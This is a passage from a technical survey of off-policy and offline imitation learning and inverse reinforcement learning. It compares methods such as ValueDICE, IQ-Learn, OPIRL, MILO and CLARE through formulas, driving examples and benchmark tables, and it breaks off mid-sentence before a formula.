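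The benchmark also favours cloning. The simulated robots have almost deterministic dynamics and start from a narrow range of states, so a clone can reproduce a complete demonstration without mistakes. With deterministic transitions, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. Keeping only one in 20 steps of each demonstration removes that advantage. When Li and colleagues did this with ten trajectories and allowed interaction, ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked. They suspect the difference comes from the optimisation, because DAC computes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the value function and ValueDICE does not.

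Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, raise three other objections.

The first is that small batches give biased gradients. The objective takes the logarithm of an average, and averaging the logarithms of small-batch estimates gives a smaller value. If $e^x$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the correct value is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, while batches of one give 1.10 on average and batches of two give 1.35. Larger batches fix this, but not the related bias inside the exponential, where the formula needs an average over next states and the data usually contain only one next state for each state and action. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) concludes that the objective is unbiased only if transitions are deterministic, and proposes another off-policy method that allows random transitions. Kostrikov and colleagues had acknowledged both biases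 and found that the simple estimates worked well enough. Their experiments are a weak test of the second bias, because the robots' dynamics are almost deterministic.

The second objection concerns the mixture with the buffer. Sun and colleagues argue that minimising the mixed divergence does not guarantee recovery of the expert, because the mixed divergence is at most $1-\alpha$ times the original one. Kostrikov and colleagues are right that the exact minimum is still at the expert's occupancy. But training stops short of that minimum, and the infinite divergence that became 0.30 shows that a policy may still be far from the expert when the mixed divergence is small.

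The third objection is that the cancellation in step 3 assumes a trajectory never ends. If it stops at step $T$, a term with weight $\gamma^T$ relative to the first one is left over. With $\gamma=0.99$, that weight is 0.37 for episodes of 100 steps and negligible for episodes of 1,000. SoftDICE removes this term by dropping the next value at the end of an episode, and avoids the logarithm by using a different distance between distributions. It recovered the expert's policy from one trajectory on the same kind of robot tasks, but regularised cloning also does well on those tasks, so the result is little evidence of whether the corrections help.

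In their work on D2-Imitation, Sun and colleagues trained ValueDICE on demonstrations from several reinforcement learning algorithms. On the half-cheetah, a running robot, ValueDICE's success depended on which algorithm had produced the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

### IQ-Learn: a reward inside a value function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the same cancellation but keep a reward. They learn a single function $Q(s,a)$, from which both the policy and the reward follow:

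$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The policy is optimal for this reward plus an entropy bonus, so the search for a policy disappears from the IRL game. What is left is

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[r(s,a) - c\,r(s,a)^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

in the version with a squared penalty of weight $c$ on the reward. With discrete actions this objective is concave in $Q$, which makes training more stable than an adversarial game.

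The last term can be estimated from the learner's stored transitions without any weights, however much the learner has changed since they were collected. This is because $V$ depends only on the state, so the term equals the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over the discounted trajectories of *any* policy that begins from the same starting states.

Garg and colleagues report that the learned rewards correlate strongly with the true ones, and that on Atari games the method performed three to seven times better than earlier methods with a third of the interaction. These results don't establish that the reward can be reused elsewhere. Since $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$, the reward has the form $\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Rewards of this form are exactly the family that Cao and colleagues showed cannot be told apart using demonstrations. The penalty determines which member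 of the family the method recovers.

As the penalty's weight approaches zero, IQ-Learn selects the reward with the smallest mean square on the demonstrations. For the driver who starts in the lane and whose behaviour fits both the steering reward and the lane reward, the selected reward gives about 2.1 for steering towards the lane plus 2.1 for being in it, minus a constant. If the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the advantage of always steering towards the lane is 6.3 under this reward, compared with 8 under the steering reward and 4.4 under the lane reward. IQ-Learn selects this compromise because the penalty favours rewards close to zero, regardless of what the driver wants.

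### LS-IQ's repair

With continuous actions, the penalty on expert data alone makes IQ-Learn unstable. In the entropy-free version of the game, the best reward is proportional to $1-d^\pi/d^E$, which has no lower limit. Garg and colleagues' own implementation also penalised the reward on the learner's data, but their derivation did not cover this. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, supply the missing analysis. With equal shares of expert and learner data in the penalty, the best reward is

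$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d^E(s,a)-d^\pi(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)+d^\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. If the expert is on the shoulder for 2% of steps and the learner for 20%, the factor multiplying the constant is $-9$ in the first formula and $-0.82$ in the second. If the expert never goes there, it is minus infinity in the first and $-1$ in the second.

The new objective is equivalent to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a positive one for expert transitions and a negative one for the learner's. Fixed rewards bound the value function, so LS-IQ can clip its training targets to those bounds. LS-IQ also corrects the policy update to account for the penalty's dependence on the policy, and it learns the values of terminal states, which IQ-Learn sets to zero. Al-Hafez and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, particularly in environments with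 terminal states.

The repair makes IQ-Learn less tolerant of old data, because the penalty now depends on the learner's occupancy. If an implementation estimates the learner's half of the penalty from a buffer with 3.8% of its steps on the shoulder, the reward target there is $-0.31$ instead of $-0.82$, so the reward is stable but out of date.

### OPOLO and OPIRL

OPOLO, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, and OPIRL, which builds on it, correct for an old buffer inside the objective. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, start from an identity for the buffer's distribution $d^R$:

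$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^R(s,a)}\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^R).$$

The first term is the return under the reward that a discriminator learns from expert data and the buffer, as in DAC. DAC omits the second term. For the buffer with 3.8% of its steps on the shoulder, the discriminator's reward there is $-0.64$, and the second term adds $-1.66$, bringing the total to the $-2.30$ that fresh data would have given.

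To get rid of the remaining averages over $d^\pi$, Hoshino and colleagues replace the second divergence with a larger one and apply the ValueDICE substitution, so the final objective uses only the buffer and starting states. This replacement can change which policy is best. Suppose each episode is a single choice between lane and shoulder, and the expert chooses the shoulder 2% of the time, while 20% of the choices in the buffer are the shoulder. Under the exact objective, the best policy chooses the shoulder 2% of the time, but under the squared version for which they prove the bound, the best policy never chooses it. The distortion disappears once the buffer's distribution matches the learner's.

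OPOLO learns from observations of states without the expert's actions, and it produces a policy and no reward to keep. OPIRL produces an explicit reward. Its discriminator has the form used in AIRL, with

$$h(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma g(s') - g(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to absorb the shaping terms, so that $r$ can be kept. AIRL comes with a proof that $r$ matches the true reward up to a constant under certain assumptions. The proof compares the expert with the current policy, so it does not automatically extend to a buffer.

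Hoshino and colleagues measured sample efficiency by giving every method one million environment steps. In the table below, the robot-arm task had 16 demonstrations and each of the other tasks had one. f-IRL is an earlier method that matches the expert's states using fresh rollouts.

| Task | Expert | OPIRL | f-IRL | AIRL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 6,992 | 7,417 | 7,579 | 1,991 | 7,374 |
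| Walker | 3,665 | 3,776 | 936 | 566 | 3,789 |
| Humanoid | 5,277 | 5,332 | 4,817 | 187 | 5,225 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,341 | 3,230 | −44 | 4,742 |
| Lifting with a robot arm | 468 | 429 | 15 | 1 | 242 |

OPIRL needs far less interaction than the two on-policy methods on most of these tasks, but it has no clear advantage over DAC, which learns no transferable reward. Its results can also be erratic. With four demonstrations instead of one, its average on the ant task fell to 2,753, with a standard deviation almost as large.

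The transfer tests are more interesting for anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward. Hoshino and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another, with five random seeds. For DAC, they transferred the policy instead of a reward.

| New environment | True reward | OPIRL | f-IRL | AIRL | DAC's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with the barrier on the other side | −8.4 | −14.4 | −120.0 | −44.4 | −32.1 |
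| Ant with legs twice as long | 5,419 | 2,024 | 554 | −43 | −4 |
| Ant with two shortened legs | 730 | 622 | 463 | −9 | −39 |

OPIRL performed best in every test. Hoshino and colleagues call its performance on the ants near-optimal, which is fair for the shortened legs, where it reaches 85% of what the true reward achieves, but not for the long legs, where it reaches 37% with a standard deviation of 1,435. They partly attribute the other methods' weak results to too little interaction. The tests therefore compare the rewards that each method can learn from limited interaction, and AIRL might do better with more data.

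### Large mixed data sets

Often the archive consists of a few expert trajectories and a great many of uncertain quality, with no chance to collect more. DemoDICE (Kim, Seo and colleagues) and SMODICE (Ma, Shen and colleagues), both from 2022, weight such an archive towards the expert and then clone it. With $d^O$ for the distribution of the whole archive, the common idea is to solve

$$\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_d\left[\log\frac{d^E}{d^O}\right] - \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^O)$$

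over all occupancies that some policy could produce, which is the same flow constraint that DrilDICE imposes. A classifier estimates the log ratio. A function $V(s)$ enforces the constraint, and the solution gives each stored step the weight

$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\left\{\log\frac{d^E}{d^O} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big] - V(s)\right\}\right).$$

DemoDICE compares state-action pairs, while SMODICE compares only states, so its demonstrations don't need to include actions. SMODICE also allows divergences other than KL.

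The number $\kappa$ sets how far the weights may depart from the archive. If each episode were a single choice, and the shoulder were chosen 20% of the time in the archive and 2% of the time by the expert, $\kappa=1$ would reproduce the expert's 2% and $\kappa=2$ would give 6.7%.

The term with $V(s')$ matters more in longer episodes. Suppose mediocre drivers in the archive sometimes steer back from the shoulder and sometimes stay there. Steering back leads to states where the expert spends time, so those steps get more weight, and the clone learns a recovery that the expert never demonstrated. Li and colleagues' reduction to cloning does not apply here because it concerns data sets that contain only the expert's trajectories. However, reweighting can only favor actions that were recorded, so the clone cannot learn this recovery if nobody in the archive ever steered back. $\log(d^E/d^O)$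 is also not worth keeping as a reward, because adding more bad driving to the archive would change it even though the expert's aims stayed the same.

### What holds up

| Method | How it handles old learner or mixed data | Reward to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL, guided cost learning | Weights trajectories by known action probabilities | Yes, an explicit one |
| ValueDICE | Adds them to both sides of the comparison | No |
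| IQ-Learn | Cancels the policy's influence | One consistent with the data, chosen by the penalty |
| LS-IQ | Uses them in place of fresh data, if at all | As for IQ-Learn, within fixed limits |
| OPOLO | Penalises departure from the buffer | No |
| OPIRL | Penalises departure from the buffer | Yes, with some evidence of transfer |
| DemoDICE, SMODICE | Weights steps, then clones | No |

These methods come from separate papers with different demonstrations and budgets, so their scores can't be used to rank them. The ideas are still in use. *RIZE* (2025), which is about adaptive regularisation, describes IQ-Learn's implicit reward and squared penalty as background. *DexDICE* (2026) extends the DICE approach to offline imitation with a safety objective, and reports costs for unsafe behaviour alongside returns. Among its eleven results for one simulated car task, the two with the highest returns,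 about 0.5, had costs of 2.4 and 2.7. No result with a cost below 1 had a return above 0.29. A correction that makes the learner better at the task may therefore not make it safer.

The telescoping identity has held up under criticism. The weak points are the logarithm in ValueDICE, the treatment of episode ends, and benchmarks on which plain cloning is good enough. A fair test of any of these methods on old data would include regularised cloning and DAC as baselines, an environment with random transitions, and demonstrations with missing steps. If the method does no better than cloning in that test, cloning is the simpler choice. If the goal is to keep a reward, the test must also include retraining in a changed environment, as Hoshino and colleagues did.

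## When coverage is partial: pessimism, learned dynamics models and fresh interaction

Weights can make ten recorded steps on the shoulder count as a hundred, but they can't add steps that nobody recorded. If the learner may reach states missing from the data, there are three ways to proceed.

| Response | Stored data it needs | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan inside a learned model of the dynamics and penalise uncertain states | Demonstrations, plus a larger set of transitions that covers what the expert does | None |
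| Mix old data with new rollouts | Demonstrations | The real environment or a simulator |
| Start new rollouts from demonstrated states | Demonstrations that record the complete state | A simulator that can start anywhere |

### MILO: a penalty inside a learned model

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, study a learner with two fixed data sets. One is a small set of expert state-action pairs. The other is a large set of transitions from a behaviour policy that may be much worse than the expert. Their algorithm, MILO, has three steps:

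1. Fit a model $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities to the large set.
2. Give each state-action pair a penalty $b(s,a)$ that is high where the model may be wrong.
3. Play the adversarial game inside the model, with $\hat J$ for the return there:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\; J(\pi_E,r) - \hat J(\pi, r-b).$$

The theory assumes a known bound $\sigma(s,a)$ on the model's error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between $\hat P$ and $P$ over next states. The penalty is $H\min(\sigma,2)$. With $H=100$ steps, a completely unknown action incurs a penalty of 200, while the total reward in an episode is at most 100, so the planner avoids such actions if it can.

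The penalty at each step is at least as large as the harm that a wrong prediction there can do. Every policy therefore earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised model. Because the policy class contains the expert's policy, MILO's policy does at least as well in the game as the expert's policy would. And the expert's policy loses only the penalties along its own route, which are small if the large data set covers that route. With $n_E$ expert pairs and $|\mathcal F|$ candidate rewards, the regret is at most

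$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}}\big[\min(\sigma,1)\big] + 2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The bound depends on the model's error only at the expert's state-action pairs, so the stored data need to cover only the expert's policy. The theorem is less useful for judging how much data is enough. Even small gaps in coverage make the bound large. If 0.1% of the expert's steps are at pairs missing from the data, the first term is 80 out of a possible 100. With 1,000 candidate rewards and $\delta=0.05$, it takes about 212,000 expert pairs to bring the second term below 1.

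For continuous states, Chang and colleagues replace the density ratio with a relative condition number, which compares how widely the expert and the data spread in each direction of feature space. Suppose a car's next position is a fixed multiple of its current one plus noise, the data range evenly from 0 to 0.5 metres off centre, and the expert drives at 0.6 metres. The density ratio is infinite, but the relative condition number is only $0.36/0.083\approx 4.3$, because a linear rule learned up to 0.5 metres also applies at 0.6. This holds only if the dynamics are linear. If there were a ditch at 0.55 metres, the relative condition number would still be 4.3, but the learned rule could fail at 0.6.

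In practice, MILO trains several neural networks on the same transitions and uses their largest disagreement as the penalty. The networks can all make the same wrong prediction, so this penalty does not have the property the proof requires. Chang and colleagues also add a cloning loss to keep the policy near the demonstrations.

The MILO experiments used five simulated robots, with a million stored transitions per robot and five random seeds. The behaviour policies that collected the transitions scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's return. On the humanoid robot, the learner had only 100 expert state-action pairs. MILO came close to the expert on three of the five robots and beat behaviour cloning and ValueDICE on all five. With one trajectory's worth of expert pairs, it matched the expert on the other two. Removing the pessimism penalty generally made results worse.

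Chang and colleagues then repeated the tests with worse behaviour policies, as a proxy for poorer coverage. In the table, a score of 1 equals the expert's.

| Robot | Original behaviour policy | Policy with about half its score | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

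The half-cheetah's performance fell from near-expert to nothing, while the same change hardly affected the ant's. A behaviour policy's score is therefore a poor indicator of whether its data are sufficient.

MILO's theoretical advantage over cloning is smaller than Chang and colleagues' comparison suggests, because they compare their bound with a cloning bound that grows with $H^2$. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, as MILO's theorem assumes, cloning from complete trajectories has a much better bound. The argument for MILO is strongest when the demonstrations are isolated state-action pairs, as they are in these tests.

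### CLARE and reward extrapolation error

MILO outputs a policy, whereas *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) aims to learn a reward that remains useful after training. It describes the main obstacle as *reward extrapolation error*, in which a reward fitted to limited demonstrations may fail to explain the task in unfamiliar states and mislead an agent that optimises it there. A flexible reward function makes this worse because the demonstrations constrain it only in states the expert visited.

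CLARE also has expert data and more varied, lower-quality data, and it also fits a dynamics model. Write $\mu_E$ for the distribution of the expert data, $\mu$ for that of all the data together, and $\hat d^{\pi}$ for the learner's occupancy in the model. The reward step minimises

$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\beta r] + Z\psi(r),$$

where $\psi$ is a regulariser and $Z$ is 1 plus the average of $\beta$. The reward falls where the learner goes in the model and rises at the expert's pairs. The weight $\beta(s,a)$ raises or lowers it further at each stored pair.

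To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues bound the loss in average reward per step, for rewards between $-1$ and 1:

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,\hat P)\big] + 2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat d^{\pi},\mu_E) + 2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_E,d^{\pi_E}).$$

The learner can lower the model-error term by spending less time where the model is poor, but this moves it away from the expert. Shifting a share $m$ of its time from one pair to another adds at most $2m$ to the middle term and reduces the model-error term by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times $m$ times the difference in model error. With $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is 198, so the shift lowers the sum of the two terms once the model's total variation error is more than about 0.01 higher at the first pair than at the second. The optimal weights therefore remove the expert's least predictable behaviour from the target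 and move its share to the pairs that the model predicts best. For example, if the expert sometimes pulls onto the shoulder for an ambulance, and few other transitions were recorded there, the target may omit this manoeuvre.

The practical version replaces the unknown model error with the networks' estimate of their uncertainty and a threshold set by the user. When the uncertainty for an expert pair exceeds the threshold, that pair's share of the target is spread evenly over all stored pairs below the threshold, including those the expert didn't produce. Suppose half of 5,000 expert pairs exceed the threshold and all the other data stay below it. Expert behaviour then makes up two-thirds of the target if there are 5,000 other pairs, but only about half if there are a million.

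Yue and colleagues tested CLARE with 10,000 stored transitions per task and seven random seeds. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy.

| Data | Task | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half expert, half random | Walker | 2,874 | 18 | 257 | 5,010 |
| Half expert, half random | Half-cheetah | 1,114 | −87 | 124 | 10,749 |
| Half expert, half medium | Walker | 3,613 | 1,674 | 1,677 | 5,010 |
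| Half expert, half medium | Half-cheetah | 4,889 | 2,375 | 2,958 | 10,749 |
| Expert only | Hopper | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 | 3,603 |
| Expert only | Half-cheetah | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 | 10,749 |

CLARE reached expert performance only with larger data sets, of up to 100,000 transitions. The best threshold differed between tasks, so Yue and colleagues tuned it. Someone without access to the environment can't tune it by trying out policies.

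They also trained a policy in the real environment with CLARE's reward. The policy learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward, which they attribute to the penalty on risky states. This is encouraging for reuse, but the data came from that same environment. As with the tabular method RLP, a low reward may only mean that data were scarce.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL in two stages

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the penalty separate from the reward. Their method, which they first released in 2023, has two stages. It fits a dynamics model to the transitions and builds from it a penalty $U(s,a)$, a negative number that is larger in size where the model is uncertain. It then looks for the reward $r_\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most likely:

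$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy in the model for $r_\theta+U$ plus an entropy bonus.

The likelihood is hard to optimise directly because $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on values that the model predicts for the next state, while the expert's next state came from the real environment. Zeng and colleagues replace the predicted next value with the value at the state that the expert actually reached. Most terms then cancel along the trajectory, which leaves

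$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Its gradient is the usual difference between expert and learner, with the learner running in the model. The replacement introduces an error proportional to the model's average error on the expert's pairs, so the transitions again need to cover only those pairs.

Zeng and colleagues prove that with enough transitions at each of those pairs, the fitted reward explains the demonstrations almost as well as the best reward in the class. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the algorithm also can't get stuck at a poor solution. The theorem assumes the expert's distribution is known, so a limited number of demonstrations adds further error. The guarantee covers predicting the expert's actions in the expert's states, which cloning also aims to do, but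 not identifying the expert's reward.

The penalty makes the fitted reward harder to reuse. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all rewards that fit a policy. In the penalised model, that formula applies to $r_\theta+U$, so the fitted reward equals the usual expression minus $U$. Suppose the expert sometimes drives on the shoulder, where the penalty is $-3$. The fitted reward there may then be 3 higher than it would be without the penalty, to account for the expert driving there anyway. Optimising the reward later without the penalty would overvalue the shoulder. Anyone who stores such a reward should also store the model and penalty.

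The choice of transition data made a large difference in tests with 5,000 expert demonstrations and six random seeds. "Medium-expert" data include transitions from an expert policy.

| Transition data | Task | Maximum likelihood | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Medium | Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
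| Medium | Walker | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Medium-expert | Half-cheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, CLARE scored far lower on the half-cheetah and the walker than it did in its own paper. They explain that when expert data are a small part of the dataset, CLARE learns to match the whole dataset. This agrees with how CLARE's weights spread the expert's share, and CLARE's own mixed tests used equal numbers of expert and other transitions. Cloning on the half-cheetah also scored 4,472 with 5,000 demonstrations in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but 242 with 10,000 expert transitions in CLARE's paper, so the cloning baseline in CLARE's paper was probably weak.

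Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned with the medium-expert data to label transitions in another data set, then ran offline reinforcement learning on the labeled data. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained by running the whole method on that second data set. So the reward transferred to new data from the same environment, though planning again included a penalty.

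### Fitting the reward and the dynamics together

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an expert's choices also reveal what the expert believes about the environment. They fit the reward and this internal model together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

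over the stored data. The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate they take the expert's beliefs to be.

With a large $\lambda$, the model has to fit the recorded transitions, but it is free elsewhere. The rest of the objective is the expert's real return minus the learner's return in the model, so maximising it makes the model as unfavourable to the learner as the data allow. For example, if nobody recorded what happens after braking on the shoulder, the model will learn to predict something bad. This has the effect of a penalty without anyone having to design one.

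When $\lambda$ is small, the method can no longer distinguish a driver's preferences from their beliefs about where their actions lead. A driver who heads for the shoulder may like being there or may wrongly expect it to lead somewhere good.

Wei and colleagues bound the difference in return between learner and expert by

$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma(C+1)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_P},$$

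where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions, $\epsilon_P$ is the model's error as a KL divergence at the expert's pairs, and $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward plus a term for the entropy. The learner must not visit any pair more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Even with $C=1$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a model error of one in a million, the second term is 28, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100. The condition on $C$ also assumes away the case in which the learner wanders off.

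Wei and colleagues tested their two algorithms on three simulated robots, using three kinds of transition data for each robot and ten expert trajectories. The algorithms did better than the other methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The maximum-likelihood method did clearly better on one half-cheetah data set. Wei and colleagues think the worst-case model was too conservative there because the data covered the expert's behavior poorly. The version that solves the joint problem more exactly usually scored higher but was less stable, alternating between near-optimal and mediocre performance during training.

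### How exploitation of a flawed model shows itself

A planner searches for actions with high predicted return, including those whose return the model overestimates by mistake. Wei and colleagues showed this in a 5-by-5 grid where the expert walks from one corner to the opposite one and diagonal moves are impossible. They fitted models to 100 expert trajectories and ran the learned policies in those models. The policy from a two-stage method without a penalty often moved diagonally, in roughly random directions. With $\lambda=0.001$, the impossible moves tended to point towards the goal. A larger $\lambda$ made them rarer.

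The estimated rewards also differed. The true reward is entirely on the goal. With rewards scaled to sum to 1 across cells, the two-stage method gave the goal 0.36, $\lambda=0.001$ gave it 0.21 and $\lambda=0.5$ gave it 0.43. The two-stage method and $\lambda=0.001$ also gave high rewards to cells far from the goal. A flawed model can therefore damage the reward as well as the policy, because the reward step has to explain the expert's route using a model that contains false shortcuts.

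In the driving example, suppose the data contain no braking on the shoulder, and the model assigns a braking car a 0.5 probability per step of returning to the lane, when the true probability is 0.04. If the car leaves the lane once in 100 steps, the model predicts that it will spend about 2% of its time on the shoulder, but it actually spends 20% there. With a reward of 1 per step in the lane, the predicted return over 100 steps is 98 and the real one is 80.

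Several checks follow, and most need no driving:

- Look through the policy's rollouts in the model for transitions that physics or the road layout rules out.
- Compare the states in those rollouts with the stored data. A policy that spends much of its time in thinly covered states is relying on guesses.
- Train a new model on the same transitions with a different random start and evaluate the finished policy in it. A large drop suggests that the policy depends on one model's quirks. A small drop is weaker evidence, since both models may make the same guess where data are missing.
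- If a short trial is possible, compare the real return with the *penalised* return in the model, using the same known reward or a simple measure such as steps in the lane. A penalty that works as MILO's theory requires makes the model's figure the lower one, apart from chance. If reality is clearly worse, the penalty is too small.

### Mixing old data with new rollouts

New rollouts can correct the model's predictions or make a model unnecessary, but the learner may need an enormous number of them. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a binary tree. At every step the learner goes left or right, and the expert always goes left. The reward step may assign a reward of 1 to both the expert's final node and some arbitrary node. To find the best policy under this reward, the learner may have to search the whole tree,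 which has about a million final nodes after 20 steps.

Most of that search is unnecessary. Ren and colleagues' regret bound only requires the policy step to match the expert's performance under each proposed reward, not to find the best policy. Their hybrid IRL uses this by training the policy on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own rollouts, so the learner keeps training on the states where the expert collects its reward.

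Wu and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea, which adds the demonstrations to the learner's replay buffer. With 16 demonstrations, the learner reached 90% of the expert's return on four simulated robots after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps. Without the demonstrations in the buffer, it did not reach 90% on any of the robots in the time allowed.

Demonstrations in the buffer don't stop a standard algorithm from trying every other branch of the tree, because nothing in the data says that those branches are bad. Wu and colleagues therefore use an offline reinforcement learning algorithm for the policy step, even though the learner can interact. Each round proceeds as follows:

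1. Train the policy on the demonstrations and all past rollouts, with rewards from the latest reward function and low values for actions outside the data.
2. Run the policy and add its trajectories to the buffer.
3. Update the reward to separate the expert from all the learner's policies so far.

In the tree, the value of going right starts low because no data support it, so the learner goes left without searching. If it does go right, the new rollouts enter the buffer and show where the mistake leads, which a purely offline method can't learn.

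Step 3 uses old learner trajectories without weights. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call algorithms of this type *dual*, meaning that the reward changes slowly by a no-regret rule and the policy step responds fully to each new reward. A standard no-regret rule picks the reward that would have done best in total against all past policies, with a regulariser to prevent sudden jumps. Old trajectories belong in that total because each one represents the policy that generated it. The guarantee again applies to the mixture of all the policies.

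The next table shows how many rounds Wu and colleagues needed to hold 90% of the expert's return for five rounds in a row. They used about 64 expert trajectories per task and three or four seeds. SAC is a standard off-policy algorithm, and the other four are offline algorithms with some form of pessimism.

| Algorithm in the policy step | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
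| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimistic methods were faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though AWAC's lead on the hopper is well within the noise. Algorithms that did well in ordinary offline reinforcement learning also tended to do well here (correlation 0.61).

Staying close to the expert's data might leave the learner unable to recover from a mistake. Wu and colleagues tested this in the half-cheetah environment by replacing the chosen action with a random one 1% of the time, while the buffer still recorded the chosen action. At their best, the learners with CQL and SAC reached 107% and 100% of the expert's return, compared with 78% for cloning. Since SAC also recovered, the ability to recover seems to come from the learner's own rollouts rather than from pessimism.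 Pessimism mattered in a maze with no added noise, where exploration is hard. There, CQL reached 97% of the expert's return, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for SAC.

These experiments all took place in simulation. Wu and colleagues also warn that pessimism may be the wrong choice when the learner can't do what the expert does, because the learner may then need a different route to the same goal.

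### Starting from demonstrated states

If a simulator can start in any state, old demonstrations can reduce exploration more directly. In a method Swamy and colleagues published in 2023, the learner starts its practice runs from states the expert visited. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues report that this exponentially reduces the interaction needed in the worst case.

In the tree, for example, the learner starts at the expert's last decision, tries both actions and keeps the better one. It then moves back one step and does the same, continuing until it reaches the root. With 20 decisions this takes 40 short runs, whereas a search from the root might have to examine a million final nodes. The learner may never find the arbitrary node where the reward step placed its extra reward, but it doesn't need to, because going left already matches the expert.

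This use of old data requires only the recorded states, but they must be complete. A simulator can't reset a car to a recorded state if the log contains the car's position but not its speed. Outside a simulator, resets are often impossible. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot that would have to start in mid-air, halfway through a backflip.

Swamy and colleagues assumed that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Without this assumption, the learner may be unable to handle the states the expert visits. For example, a human driver might use a narrow gap because they can see a mirror that the car's cameras don't cover. A car that can't enter the gap safely gains little from practising inside it.

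Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues (2024) showing that no algorithm can handle this in general. For some problems with a class of $M$ policies, where $M$ can be as large as $2^H$, getting within $1/4$ of the best return takes on the order of $M$ queries, either to a simulator or to an expert who reports the value of any action. The obstacle is the amount of interaction, since a moderate number of demonstrations would be enough to find a good policy by comparing every pair of policies, although that comparison is infeasible for neural networks.

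Efficient learning therefore needs a further condition. Take a learner's policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, and let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ before continuing with $\pi$. The completeness error is

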